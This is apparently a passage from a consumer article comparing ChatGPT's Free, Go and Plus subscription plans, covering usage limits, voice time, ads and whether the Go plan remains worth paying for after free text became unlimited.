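| Everyday text | Unlimited, subject to abuse guardrails | Unlimited, subject to abuse guardrails | Depends on the model and thinking level |
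| Images and uploads | Limited; 3 files a day | More than Free | More than Go |
| Voice in 24 hours | Limited, smaller model | 3 hours, smaller model | 3 hours, larger model |
| Library storage | 512 MB | No number found | No number found |
| Scheduled tasks | 3 active, at most daily | No number found; no app triggers | No number found; app triggers included |
| Work | Desktop app only | Desktop app only | Web, phone and desktop |
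| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra | Wider choice of models, including GPT-6 Astra |
| Ads | Possible | Possible | None |

Creating custom GPTs, a common reason to pay, is no longer a benefit of any of these plans. In August, TechRepublic told readers that a paid plan would let them create custom GPTs, but OpenAI stated in its December FAQ that nobody can create new ones on a personal account, including on Go, Plus and Pro.

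### Whether Go is still worth paying for

The day after the announcement, Rahmoune (2026) suggested in *ChatGPT : les conversations avec GPT-5.6 Luna deviennent illimitées pour les utilisateurs gratuits* that the update would reopen the debate over whether Go was worth having. Go's higher message cap no longer sets it apart, and OpenAI did not lower the plan's price or announce a new benefit to replace that advantage.

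Go subscribers also don't get the larger model or an ad-free ChatGPT, the two features that most clearly separate Plus from the Free plan. The complaint about missing reasoning models in The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* applies equally to Go subscribers. They may also see ads related to their questions, such as one for salad dressing after asking for a Caesar salad recipe, an example Engadget gave for free accounts.

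New features have not given Go much advantage over Free either. OpenAI has often released them to Plus and higher plans first, as it did with Work on phones and Google Drive in the Library. When it later extends a feature to Free and Go, both tend to get it at the same time. For example, Plus subscribers in the US could connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT from June, and OpenAI offered this to both Free and Go users in October.

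It is also hard to tell what a Go subscription includes. For example, OpenAI's published limits don't show whether Go allows 20 images a week. OpenAI can change the plan too, as it did in September when it moved Go subscribers to the smaller voice model.

Go still eases some of the Free plan's limits. A teacher who uploads five worksheets every evening would reach the Free limit after the third. Go would likely cover all five, and it costs $96 a year, compared with $240 for Plus. Go also has a longer memory and a larger context window, which would help with a long conversation about a novel or a house renovation. For people who talk to ChatGPT a lot, the three hours of voice are probably the best reason to subscribe, because OpenAI has published the amount.

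TechRepublic recommends staying on Free until a specific limit repeatedly gets in the way. That is good advice, but it helps to check which limits still exist. On 13 August, the week OpenAI had promised unlimited text, TechRepublic still listed GPT-5.5 Instant as the free default and warned of a cap on its use. Anyone who bought Go because of that warning would have paid for messages that were already free or about to be.

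Most people who only type questions no longer have a good reason to pay for Go. People who keep reaching the image or upload limits, or who want regular voice practice, may find it worth 8 dollars. Go won't fix wrong or shallow answers, because it uses the same model as Free. People with that problem would do better to spend the extra 12 dollars on Plus.

OpenAI bills Go by the month, so existing subscribers could test whether it is worth paying for by cancelling, using the Free plan for a few weeks and counting how often they hit a limit. If they hit one four times in a month, going back to Go would cost about $2 for each interruption avoided.
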